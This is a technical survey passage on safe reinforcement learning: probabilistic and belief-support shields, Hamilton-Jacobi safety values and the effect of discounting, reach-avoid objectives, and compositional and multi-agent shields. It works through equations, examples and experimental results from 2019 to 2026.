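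Without a simulator that can start in any state, the agent has to collect the data itself. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, their program uses the agent's experience to update an interval for each transition's probability and compute a new shield. The shield is memoryless and allows an action if, under the worst-case probabilities in these intervals, the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the safest action's.

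At first, such a shield cannot tell a dangerous action from one that the agent has rarely tried. It may therefore block harmless actions, and the agent then never collects the data that would show they are harmless. To prevent this, the agent takes a random action in 5% of steps, ignoring the shield. When Brorholt and colleagues made these random actions obey the shield, the agent missed better routes in two environments. Ignoring the shield gives up a formal guarantee during training. Even without this exploration, a memoryless shield that judges one action at a time could not keep the total risk below 5%.

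Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five environments. In most, the adaptive shield led to about as many failures during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. In one task, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The final policy failed in about 4% of episodes with the adaptive shield and in 99.2% without a shield, but its average reward was 8.27 with the shield and 30.35 without it. In an aircraft collision task, the final policy with the adaptive shield still failed in 8.3% of episodes. The shield usually found no action that met the 0.95 requirement, so it fell back to the safest ones available.

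The shield's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, can also affect whether it detects a danger. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes, as often as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and never failed.

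## Safety values learned by reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2026

A shield computed from a finite model works with a list of states. The states of robots and vehicles are made of real numbers, such as position and speed, and cannot all be listed, so control engineers describe the safe set with a function instead. They choose a margin h(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure and is negative in failure states. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin from s onwards if the agent keeps this minimum as high as it can. A negative value means the agent cannot avoid failure.

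Suppose a car is driving towards a wall 20 metres away and can brake at 5 m/s². The margin is its distance from the wall. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so its safety value is 10. At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres and would overshoot the wall by 20, so its value is −20. The margin is 20 in both cases, so only the value shows that the faster car will crash.

If time advances in steps and each action has a single outcome s′, the safety value satisfies

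$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

This is the continuous counterpart of computing a safe set backwards from the bad states. The agent needs no memory, because it can always take the action whose next state has the highest value. A safety filter uses the same function at runtime. It lets any other policy drive the car but overrides any action that would make the value negative.

### From differential games to grids

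Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit and evasion in continuous time in his 1965 book on differential games, where two players steer the same system with opposite aims. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe how reachability analysis adapted this theory. A classical differential game adds up a cost over time, while a safety problem depends only on the worst moment. Ian Mitchell and colleagues gave a standard formulation in 2005, in which the safety value solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

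$$0 = \min\Bigl\{h(x) - V(x,t),\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\cdot f(x,u,d)\Bigr\}.$$

Here f is the rate at which the state x changes when the agent applies the control u and an opponent applies the disturbance d. The second expression in the braces is the rate at which the value changes along a run when both sides play optimally. The equation keeps the value at or below the current margin. While the value is strictly below the margin, it stays constant along such a run, because the run has yet to reach its smallest margin. The opponent may react to the agent's current control but cannot foresee later ones.

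A solver sets V equal to h at a final time and works backwards in time on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million values and six need 10¹², which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, by Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues, puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, by Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), puts it at roughly six.

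### Why learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning can replace the grid with a neural network that estimates the value from sampled transitions. But standard methods rely on an update that is a contraction, meaning it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting point.

The safety equation lacks this property. For a state with margin 1 whose only action leads back to it, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies, although the true value is 1. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that this can happen in every state at once. If no margin is below −L, an estimate that gives every state the same number below −L never changes. The iteration finds the true value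 if it starts from h, but a learner that starts with arbitrary network weights, or makes one large error on the way, is not guaranteed to find it.

To fix this with a discount, Akametalu and colleagues subtracted the largest margin L from the margin at time t, multiplied the result by γᵗ, and added L back. Multiplying the margin itself by γᵗ would shrink positive margins too, so a car that always stays 20 metres from a wall would appear to get ever closer to it.

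Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought a discounted equation to reinforcement learning:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

As with discounted rewards, the run in effect stops at each state with probability 1 − γ, and if it stops, only the current margin counts. The update is now a contraction with factor γ, so 1 is the only solution for the state that leads back to itself. Fisac and colleagues checked safe sets learned with Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, and also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. For an 18-dimensional system, a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10³⁶ values.

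### When the discount hides a failure

The discount also changes the computed values. Suppose an agent has no choice of action and passes through states with margins 2, 1 and −1, then stays in the last one. The true value of all three states is −1.

| State | Margin | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −0.52 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | −1 |

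At γ = 0.9, the second state's value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and the first state's value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. Both are correctly negative. At γ = 0.5, the first state's value is +1, so the state appears safe even though an unavoidable failure is two steps away. The first state's value has the correct sign only if γ is above about 0.78.

The further away the failure is, the higher γ must be. If the margin is 1 until the agent fails after k steps, when it drops to −1, the discounted value at the start is 1 − 2γᵏ. This value is positive when the failure is at least 69 steps away for γ = 0.99, and at least 693 steps away for γ = 0.999.

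These errors can only raise the value, because discounting mixes in the current margin, which is never below the minimum that the undiscounted equation uses. They can therefore make an unsafe state look safe, but never the reverse. Learners often begin with a small γ, which speeds up convergence, and raise it slowly towards 1.

### Averaging over random outcomes

The equation above assumes that each action has one outcome. If outcomes are random, a learner has to combine the values of several possible next states, and the obvious way is to average them. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put this average inside the minimum.

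Consider a machine with margin 1 that breaks with probability 0.01 at each step and then stays in a failure state with margin −1. It eventually breaks with probability 1. Its discounted value satisfies

$$V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma\,(0.99\,V - 0.01), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1-1.01\gamma}{1-0.99\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, this value is about +0.005, so the machine counts as safe. At γ = 0.999, it is about −0.82. The machine lasts 100 steps on average, and with γ = 0.99 the imagined run also stops after about 100 steps. It survives slightly more than half of these runs, which makes the average slightly positive.

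Raising γ does not solve every such problem. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of leading to a permanently safe state with margin 1, and otherwise leads to a permanent failure state with margin −1. The average is 0.8 however close γ is to 1, so it is positive even though the action fails one time in ten. If the designer instead assigns the failure state a margin of −10, the average becomes −0.1. The sign therefore depends on the designer's units for measuring failure and does not correspond to any particular probability of failure.

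Using the worst possible outcome instead of the average makes the sign of the safety value meaningful again, but the result is as strict as a classical shield. If the noise is unbounded, as in the usual Gaussian model, every state may count as unsafe.

### Reaching a target without failing

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues extended the method to reach-avoid objectives. They add a second margin ℓ(s), which is positive in target states. With signs chosen so that a positive value means success, their equation is

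$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{h(s),\ \max\bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

Because of the inner maximum, the agent's arrival can occur in either the current state or a later one. The outer minimum makes the value negative if the agent fails before it arrives.

Solving the reach and safety problems separately and intersecting the answers would give the wrong set. The intersection would include states from which an agent can either reach the target or stay safe, but not both. It would also leave out states from which failure is unavoidable in the long run but the agent can reach the target first.

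The discounted version is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(s),h(s)\} + \gamma\min\Bigl\{h(s),\ \max\bigl\{\ell(s),\max_a V(s')\bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

A run that stops early now counts as a success only if the agent is already at the target. The discount can therefore make a reachable target look unreachable, but not the reverse. Suppose an agent on a safe path reaches the target after k steps, with both margins equal to 1 there and ℓ equal to −1 before that. Its discounted value is 2γᵏ − 1. At γ = 0.99, this value is negative if the target is 69 or more steps away, even though success is certain. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set lies inside the true one for every γ and that, under mild conditions, it approaches the true set as γ tends to 1.

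The proof applies to the exact solution of the equation, which a neural network only approximates. Hsu and colleagues ran their learned policies in simulation and compared the outcomes with the networks' predictions. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails.

| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that turns quickly | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
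| Car that turns slowly | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker against defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

An exact solution would have produced no false successes. To remove them for the two cars, Hsu and colleagues simulated the learned policy from the state being checked instead of relying on the predicted value. If the simulator is accurate and the simulated car reaches the target safely, the real car will too. A safety filter can run this test before each action and switch to the learned policy when the test fails.

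Simulation gives weaker evidence when there is an opponent. In the last task, one car tries to reach a target while another tries to catch it, and both follow learned policies. Hsu and colleagues took starting states from which the attacker won in simulation and searched through 3¹⁰ action sequences for the defender. In 33% of these states, they found a sequence that stopped the attacker, so the attacker had won there because the learned defender played badly.

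The reach-avoid equation has a practical advantage over ordinary rewards: it needs no penalty for failure. On a simple steering task, an agent trained on the sum of rewards and penalties learned a good policy only when the penalty was well chosen. When two thin obstacles stood in front of the target, that agent failed to steer around them from the central region, while the reach-avoid agent succeeded almost everywhere.

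### The safety value as a constraint

Most agents have a task besides staying safe, so a common approach maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost of violations below a limit. It multiplies the cost by a penalty weight and adjusts the weight during learning, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit. The constraint applies only to the average, so if each crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten satisfies it.

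Yu and colleagues replaced the budget with a safety value in 2022. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) restates their formulation. From every starting state where safety is possible, the policy maximises reward but must keep its own safety value on the safe side. From other starting states, where no policy can prevent a violation, it minimises the worst violation. Ganai and colleagues followed in 2023 with a related method that also covers random dynamics.

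The condition applies to every such state separately, so good behaviour in one state cannot make up for a crash in another. It can also split the allowed actions into separate groups. A quadrotor heading for an obstacle, for example, may be able to pass on the left or right but not fly straight on. Many learning methods draw actions from a single bell curve, and a curve wide enough to include both routes also includes the collision course between them. Li and colleagues instead train a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in several steps and can represent separate groups of actions. In their tests on simulated quadrotors and an F-16 model, it had the best or nearly the best task performance and rarely classified unsafe states as safe. On two further tasks with speed limits, it violated the limits least of the methods compared.

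Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, learned a safety value from recorded driving at the limits of tyre grip. Their margin combines the distance to an obstacle with the stability of the car, because a swerve that avoids the obstacle may cause a spin. Their formula makes the combined margin slightly lower than the smaller of the two, so this step is conservative. In simulation and with a real vehicle on slippery ground, their policy reached its goal more often than the baselines, moved more smoothly and kept larger margins. However, they turn the safety value into a cost and constrain only its expected total, so the constraint can be met on average while individual runs are unsafe.

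### Discounts that preserve the sign

Learned methods still used the 2019 equation in 2026, including those of Li and Rao and their colleagues. Two other 2026 papers change the discount so that it no longer affects which states count as safe.

Solanki and colleagues use a running cost that is zero outside a given set and negative inside it. For a safety objective, the agent receives a penalty at every moment in a failure state and nothing otherwise. Discounting shrinks a penalty but never removes it or changes its sign, so the total is 0 if the agent can avoid failure and negative if it cannot, whatever the discount. This is an ordinary discounted reward, so standard learning algorithms apply without changes.

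El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the minimum over time but multiply the margin itself by the discount. They take this value from earlier work by Choi and colleagues and prove that it is the only solution of an equation whose update is a contraction. For a safety objective in discrete time, the equation becomes

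$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{h(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

This is the plain discounting that Akametalu and colleagues had rejected in 2018 because it shrinks positive margins. It does not change their sign, however. The table compares the formulations on the forced path with margins 2, 1 and −1, and on a state whose margin stays at 1 forever. The running cost is −1 per step in the failure state, and L is 2 in the shifted version.

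| Formulation | First state of the path, γ = 0.9 | First state of the path, γ = 0.5 | Permanently safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted margin (2018) | −0.43 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Mixed with current margin (2019) | −0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Running cost (2026) | −8.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Discounted margin (2026) | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0 |

The 2026 formulations have the correct sign in both columns, but they give every permanently safe state the value 0. El-Hajj and colleagues define the states that can reach a set as those with a value of at most 0. Without a time limit, every state passes this test, so the test must require a value strictly below 0.

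The agent can no longer tell from a value of 0 whether it is one metre or a hundred metres from danger. A value of 0 is also hard to distinguish from the value of a distant failure. If the agent will fail with margin −1 after 100 steps, the discounted margin at γ = 0.9 is about −0.00003, which a network with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish from 0.

Both papers prove their results for deterministic systems. The sign would also be correct after averaging over random outcomes in a finite model, because safe states contribute 0 and cannot cancel out a failure. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.01 per step, the discounted-margin equation gives about −0.50 at γ = 0.99, whereas the 2019 equation gave +0.005. But if the probability is one in a million, the value rises to about −0.0001. An estimate accurate only to within 0.01 could not distinguish this from 0, so having the correct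 sign in the exact value does not remove the limits on what can be learned from samples.

With a known model, a program can bound the error in the safety value. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) also defines a discounted safety value whose sign correctly indicates whether a state is safe, then computes upper and lower bounds on it over a finite grid. A state is safe if its lower bound is positive and unsafe if its upper bound is negative. Otherwise, it is undecided. The method resembles interval iteration, and the grid again restricts it to systems with few variables.

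### One equation for several tasks

Hamilton-Jacobi theory had separate methods for five tasks with a deadline: being in a given set at the deadline, reaching a target before it, avoiding failure until it, and each of the first two while also avoiding failure. Hirsch and colleagues generalise all five in a single task. The agent succeeds by either reaching a target before the deadline or being in a given set at the deadline, and it must avoid failure until it succeeds. Each of the five tasks corresponds to a particular choice of these sets.

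When there is an opponent, an agent can sometimes guarantee this combined task even though it can guarantee neither part alone. Suppose the opponent can block a robot's way to the charger or to the garage, but not both. The robot cannot guarantee reaching a destination chosen in advance, but it can guarantee reaching one of the two by waiting to see which way is blocked. Solving the two tasks separately would miss this. The value also depends on the time left, so a policy based on it must track time as well as the current state.

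Rao and colleagues combine safety with ordinary reward. Leaving out the opponent that their full version includes, the equation for action a in state s is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,h\} + \gamma\min\Bigl\{r + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr],\ Y(s,a)\Bigr\},$$

where r is the reward and Y is the discounted safety value of the current policy after action a. The safety value acts as a cap on the reward that the agent can expect. If an action leads out of the safe set, Y is negative and pulls the whole score down, however large the later rewards would be. Rewards are never negative, so safe actions score at least 0 and the agent prefers them.

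The cap must not interfere among safe actions, or the agent would give up reward to gain unnecessary distance from danger. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a large constant K. Their proof requires

$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where R_max is the largest reward and δ is the smallest safety value that the safe policies allow. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. Such large factors can make training unstable, so in practice they choose K by trial and error.

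The two estimates depend on each other, because Q determines the policy and the policy determines Y. Rao and colleagues update Y faster than Q so that it can follow the changing policy. For a finite model, they prove that once the estimates are close enough to ones that describe a safe policy, the policy remains safe and its reward converges to the best that any safe policy can achieve. The proof assumes that every action with some chance of leaving the safe set has a clearly negative safety value. The action that failed one time in ten and averaged 0.8 violates this assumption.

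The experiments use neural networks and 11 simulated control tasks, with a learned opponent that disturbs the agent. Rao and colleagues trained five policies per task and ran each for 300 episodes. The table shows mean reward and mean cost on four of the tasks, where a cost of 0 means no violations. The safety filter overrides a separately trained policy, and PPO-Lag constrains the expected cost.

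| Task | Combined equation | Safety filter | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0.00 | 1,074; 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870; 0.00 | 973; 0.00 | 3,963; 0.25 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783; 0.00 | 986; 0.01 | 2,214; 152.87 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 1,842; 0.01 | 547; 0.35 | 1,583; 1.56 |

The combined method's highest mean cost on any task was 0.03. The filter was about as safe on most tasks but usually earned much less reward. PPO-Lag sometimes earned more reward but had more violations.

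### What a learned value does not prove

A policy that completes 300 independent episodes without failing could still have a true failure probability as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 1,500 episodes per task in the experiments by Rao and colleagues came from five different policies, so they do not give a tighter bound for any single policy. A stronger opponent than the learned one might also find failures that the tests missed, as the search against Hsu and colleagues' attacker did.

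A small training error does not prove safety either. If the two sides of a discounted equation differ by at most e in every state, the learned value is within e/(1 − γ) of the exact solution, because the update is a contraction with factor γ. With γ = 0.999 and e = 0.001, this allows an error of 1, which can make a margin of 1 look like a failure or the reverse. A smaller γ tightens the bound, but in the 2019 equation it also hides failures that are closer in time. The bound applies only if the difference is at most e in every state, and training measures it only in the states it samples. Checking an inequality over a whole region requires other methods, which produce certificates.

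The theory also does not make the learning process safe, because the convergence proof for reach-avoid Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including the fatal ones. This is acceptable in a simulator, but an agent learning on a real machine would need a shield or filter that already works.

Finally, these methods assume that the agent observes the full state, which Rao and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. If the car approaching the wall measures only its distance, it gets the same reading of 20 metres at 10 m/s and at 20 m/s. A value computed from that reading alone is the same in both cases, although only the slower car can stop in time. Remembering one earlier reading would be enough to distinguish the two cases here, because a tenth of a second ago the slower car was 21 metres from the wall and the faster one was 22.

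## Shields for agents that cannot see the state, 2020 to 2026

When an agent cannot see the state, like the car that measures only its distance from a wall, a shield has to check each action against every state the agent might be in. It can track this set of states, called the belief support, and block every action that could lead out of the winning region. However, a model with a few hundred states can have more supports than a computer could list, so computing the largest winning region is often impractical.

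In 2020, Junges and colleagues made the approach practical by searching for a large winning region instead of the largest one. A smaller region still gives a safe shield if every support in it has an action that cannot lead out of the region. However, the shield may block some harmless actions.

### Building a winning region with a solver

A satisfiability solver looks for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In 2016, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies used one to find memoryless policies for almost-sure reachability. In their formula, some variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation, and others record which states the agent can then reach. The formula excludes bad states and requires a path to the target from every state reached. If the task needs memory, the user has to guess how much and add it to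 the model first.

Junges and colleagues run many such searches, each building on the results of earlier ones. In their example maze, three passages lead down from the left end, middle and right end of a corridor. The target is at the bottom of the middle passage, and the other two end in traps. The agent sees only which neighbouring cells are open, so all three passages look the same halfway down.

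An agent that starts at an unknown end of the corridor can win without memory. It walks away from the end, moves left or right at random until it reaches the middle, and then goes down. An agent halfway down one of the outer passages has to go up first. No memoryless policy can do this and still win, because the same observation in the middle passage requires the agent to go down. A second search finds the policy "go up, then follow the first policy". In general, the procedure works as follows:

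1. Start with a region that contains only supports made up of target states.
2. Ask the solver for a policy that wins from some support outside the region. The policy may switch to one found earlier, provided that the earlier policy wins from every state the agent might be in at that point.
3. Add the new winning supports to the region and keep the policy for later searches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solver finds nothing new.

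Each switch requires the agent to remember which policy it is following, but the user does not have to fix the amount of memory in advance. The solver also checks each possible state separately for a path to the target, so it avoids the error that the belief-support MDP produced for the robot that could only push.

Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so the program stores the support without listing its subsets, as the 2007 algorithm for games does. One stored support with 80 states therefore represents about 10²⁴ supports. The table shows results for six grid environments on one core of a laptop.

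| Environment | States | Supports | Supports in the region found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s |
| Refuel, 7 × 7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3 s |
| Evade, 7 × 7 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 s |
| Avoid, 7 × 7 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s |
| Intercept, 7 × 7 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 s |
| Obstacle, 8 × 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 s |

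The search can miss winning supports that need more complicated memory. Junges and colleagues write that it found the largest region on their benchmarks, but the model checker they used for comparison finished on only three of 12 models, none of which is in the table. The small region for Intercept could mean that few supports are winning or that the search missed some.

### A learning agent behind the shield

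Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined these winning regions with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. After each observation, a tracker updates the belief support. The shield then lists the actions that keep every possible next support in the winning region, and the agent's neural network chooses from this list.

The tracker stores one bit per state, or about 750 bytes for the largest model in the experiments, which has 5,976 states. A tracker with n bits can have up to 2ⁿ memory values, so storing the exponential number of values that the theory requires takes only n bits. Working out in advance which supports are winning is the computationally demanding part.

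Carr and colleagues give separate guarantees for avoiding bad states and for reaching the target. Every policy that takes only allowed actions avoids the bad states, but it may stay in the winning region forever without reaching the target. The policy reaches the target with probability 1 if it is also fair, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action, and if the allowed actions leave a path to the target open. There is no upper limit on how long this takes.

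When the state is hidden, a policy can be fair by Junges and colleagues' definition and still fail. They define fairness by how often the agent takes each action in each support. Suppose a door can open only at every second step, the agent does not know which steps these are, and a push at the right moment works half the time. The support always contains both possibilities. An agent that alternates between pushing and waiting takes both actions infinitely often, so it counts as fair. But with probability ½ it starts on the wrong step and only ever pushes when the door can't open. A policy that always gives each allowed action at least some fixed probability, such as 1%, does not have this problem.

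### Which errors in the model matter

If the graph of possible transitions is exactly right, both guarantees hold whatever the probabilities are. If it is wrong, the consequences depend on the kind of error:

- **Extra transitions** are harmless if the agent only has to avoid bad states. They can add states to the support, which makes the shield stricter. They can, however, invalidate the guarantee of reaching the target. If the model wrongly includes a transition that opens a locked door, the shield may let the agent wait in front of it forever.
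- **Missing transitions** can invalidate both guarantees. If the robot sometimes slides two cells and the model allows for only one, the tracker may drop the robot's real position from the support. The shield then judges actions for positions where the robot is not.

One sentence in the paper reverses the condition for avoidance, but the formal definition requires the model to contain every real transition.

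### What the shield and the tracker contributed

Carr and colleagues tested five learning algorithms (DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE) on the same six kinds of environment, with 37 to 5,976 states. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze without knowing where it starts or how far each move takes it. In Refuel, a rover has noisy readings of its position and battery. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must not meet moving robots, and in Intercept it has to catch one. In Rocks, it has to collect a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone. Computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

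The table gives the number of violations for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six environments. An episode can have at most one violation.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent failed in 63% of its training episodes. The zeros recorded with shields follow from the theorem, because the simulated environments and the shields came from the same models. They therefore do not show what happens when a model is wrong.

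The shield also sped up learning, because rewards in these environments are rare and an agent that crashes early never finds them. In Obstacle, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it reached the exit after about 47. The effect was small in Evade, where the shield seldom blocked an action, and a shielded random agent still reached the goal only 8% of the time. In Refuel, an unshielded agent could do better when episodes were very short, because it risked running out of fuel while the shielded agent went back to recharge.

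The tracker alone improved learning less than the shield did, and it did not prevent violations. In Obstacle, a DQN agent given the support estimated a value of 784 for moving south, against 733 for the next best action. It moved south because the gain from the likelier positions outweighed the loss from the others, and it hit a trap. Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed, but it performed worse than a shielded agent given only the observation. The tracker did help shielded agents. In Obstacle, shielded REINFORCE needed about 2,000 episodes to learn the task without the support, and far fewer with it.

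In the last two rows of the table, the agent trained behind the shield for 1,000 episodes before losing it. Switching the shield off suddenly led to many failures, because the agent had never been able to take dangerous actions and so had not learned to avoid them. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell slowly to zero, so the agent could learn from occasional penalties while it still had some protection. Part of the difference between the two versions during learning arose because the gradual shield was still blocking some actions, but the difference persisted afterwards.

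### Planning with sampled states

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds the same winning regions to POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures before each action. POMCP represents the belief by a sample of states, which can miss an unlikely but dangerous state. If a state has probability 0.01, a sample of 100 states misses it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The shield then checks a support that is too small, an error that an exact tracker would avoid.

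Other planners also compute only part of the winning region. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a planner that considers only the supports the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps, and recomputes the region as other agents move. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) extends the search for a sufficient subset of winning supports to objectives written in temporal logic.

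### Dividing the model into parts

Sheng and colleagues also divided large models into smaller ones, such as the rooms of a building. They first computed the winning region of the room that contains the target. The entrances from which the agent can win then became targets for the neighbouring rooms.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Each part of the model has its own tracker and shield, and the agent may take only the actions that every local shield allows. Four rooms with ten states each have about 10¹² possible supports together, but only 4 × 1,023 = 4,092 if we count each room's supports separately. Each part also includes the states just outside it, so its shield can block a step into a bad neighbouring state.

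The proof shows that no sequence of allowed actions enters a bad state, but not that the agent always has an allowed action. For example, if the agent might be in either of two rooms, and has to move left in one and right in the other, the local shields have no action in common, so no action is allowed.

The table compares the largest models for which they computed a single shield and a set of local shields.

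| Environment | Single shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 states, 6,314 s | 401 states, 1,605 s |
| Refuel | 1,201 states, 816 s | 4,609 states, 860 s |
| Evade | 10,368 states, 1,510 s | size not reported, 9,601 s |
| Intercept | 9,690 states, 1,861 s | 49,235 states, 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim an improvement of two orders of magnitude. The reported state counts increase by a factor of at most about five, although the number of supports may have grown much more. Agents with local shields had no violations. They completed 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both groups completed 95% after training. The violation counts for unshielded agents are not an independent comparison because they are identical to those from 2022, which covered six environments instead of four. The researchers chose all the divisions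 by hand.

### Several agents that cannot communicate

Suppose two robots stand next to the same empty cell. Either may enter it, but not both. A central shield can let one robot enter whenever the other waits. If each robot has its own shield and the shields cannot communicate, every combination of actions they allow must be safe, so only one shield can allow its robot to enter. In general, local shields are therefore strictly more conservative than a central one, as *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

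Giving a shield memory can recover some of the lost options. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) discusses two robots without sensors that have to reach their targets without colliding. Their observations never change, so a shield that uses only the current observation cannot help. Instead, the designer writes a sequence of safe positions, and a program turns it into a local shield for each robot. Each shield keeps track of the current step. In general, each local shield stores which situations are consistent with its own robot's observations.

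Yang and Yoshida tested two shields with robots that moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles. The table shows the results without a shield and with the more permissive of the two.

| Robots | How far they see | Collision | No safe action left | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
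| 2 | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | no shield | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The shield prevented every collision, but with poor sensors it often reached a point where it could not guarantee that any action was safe. The stricter shield always left at least one action available, but it mostly kept the robots where they were, and at most 5.5% of runs on this grid succeeded.

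### Where the transition graph comes from

The main objection to all these shields is that someone has to supply the transition graph. Pranger and Könighofer write that building a model takes expertise in formal methods and considerable engineering effort. They provide ready-made models for Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. This helps researchers who want to try shielding, but someone with a new robot still has to build a model.

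A graph is easier to obtain than exact probabilities, and a designer who is unsure whether a transition is possible can add it to the graph. Adding transitions is safe for avoidance, but it can make the shield useless. Suppose a camera reports whether an aircraft is left or right of the runway's centre line, and each report is wrong 1% of the time. Because any report could be wrong, the support, which is the set of states the aircraft might be in, always contains both sides. If the aircraft has to steer right on one side and left on the other, no action is safe for both, so the shield blocks every action.

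Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address this problem by reintroducing probabilities. They assume the designer knows how the system moves, and they use labelled data to estimate an interval for each of the camera's error rates. They start with a shield for a visible state and allow an action only if that shield would probably allow it under every belief consistent with the intervals. If each error rate is at most 3% and both sides are initially equally likely, one report of "left" gives a belief in "left" of at least 0.97. A shield with a threshold of 0.95 would then let the aircraft steer right. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with a chosen confidence. They could compute the sets of beliefs only for the smaller models, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee.

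Another approach is to learn the graph from observed behaviour, as Tappler et al. (2022) do in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, where the learned model allows for random outcomes. But samples can miss a rare transition, and a support-based shield loses its safety guarantee if the graph omits one. Heck and colleagues write that learned models can provide provable safety only if they come with formal guarantees of their accuracy. Such guarantees are harder to obtain when the state is hidden, because the learner does not see which transitions occurred.

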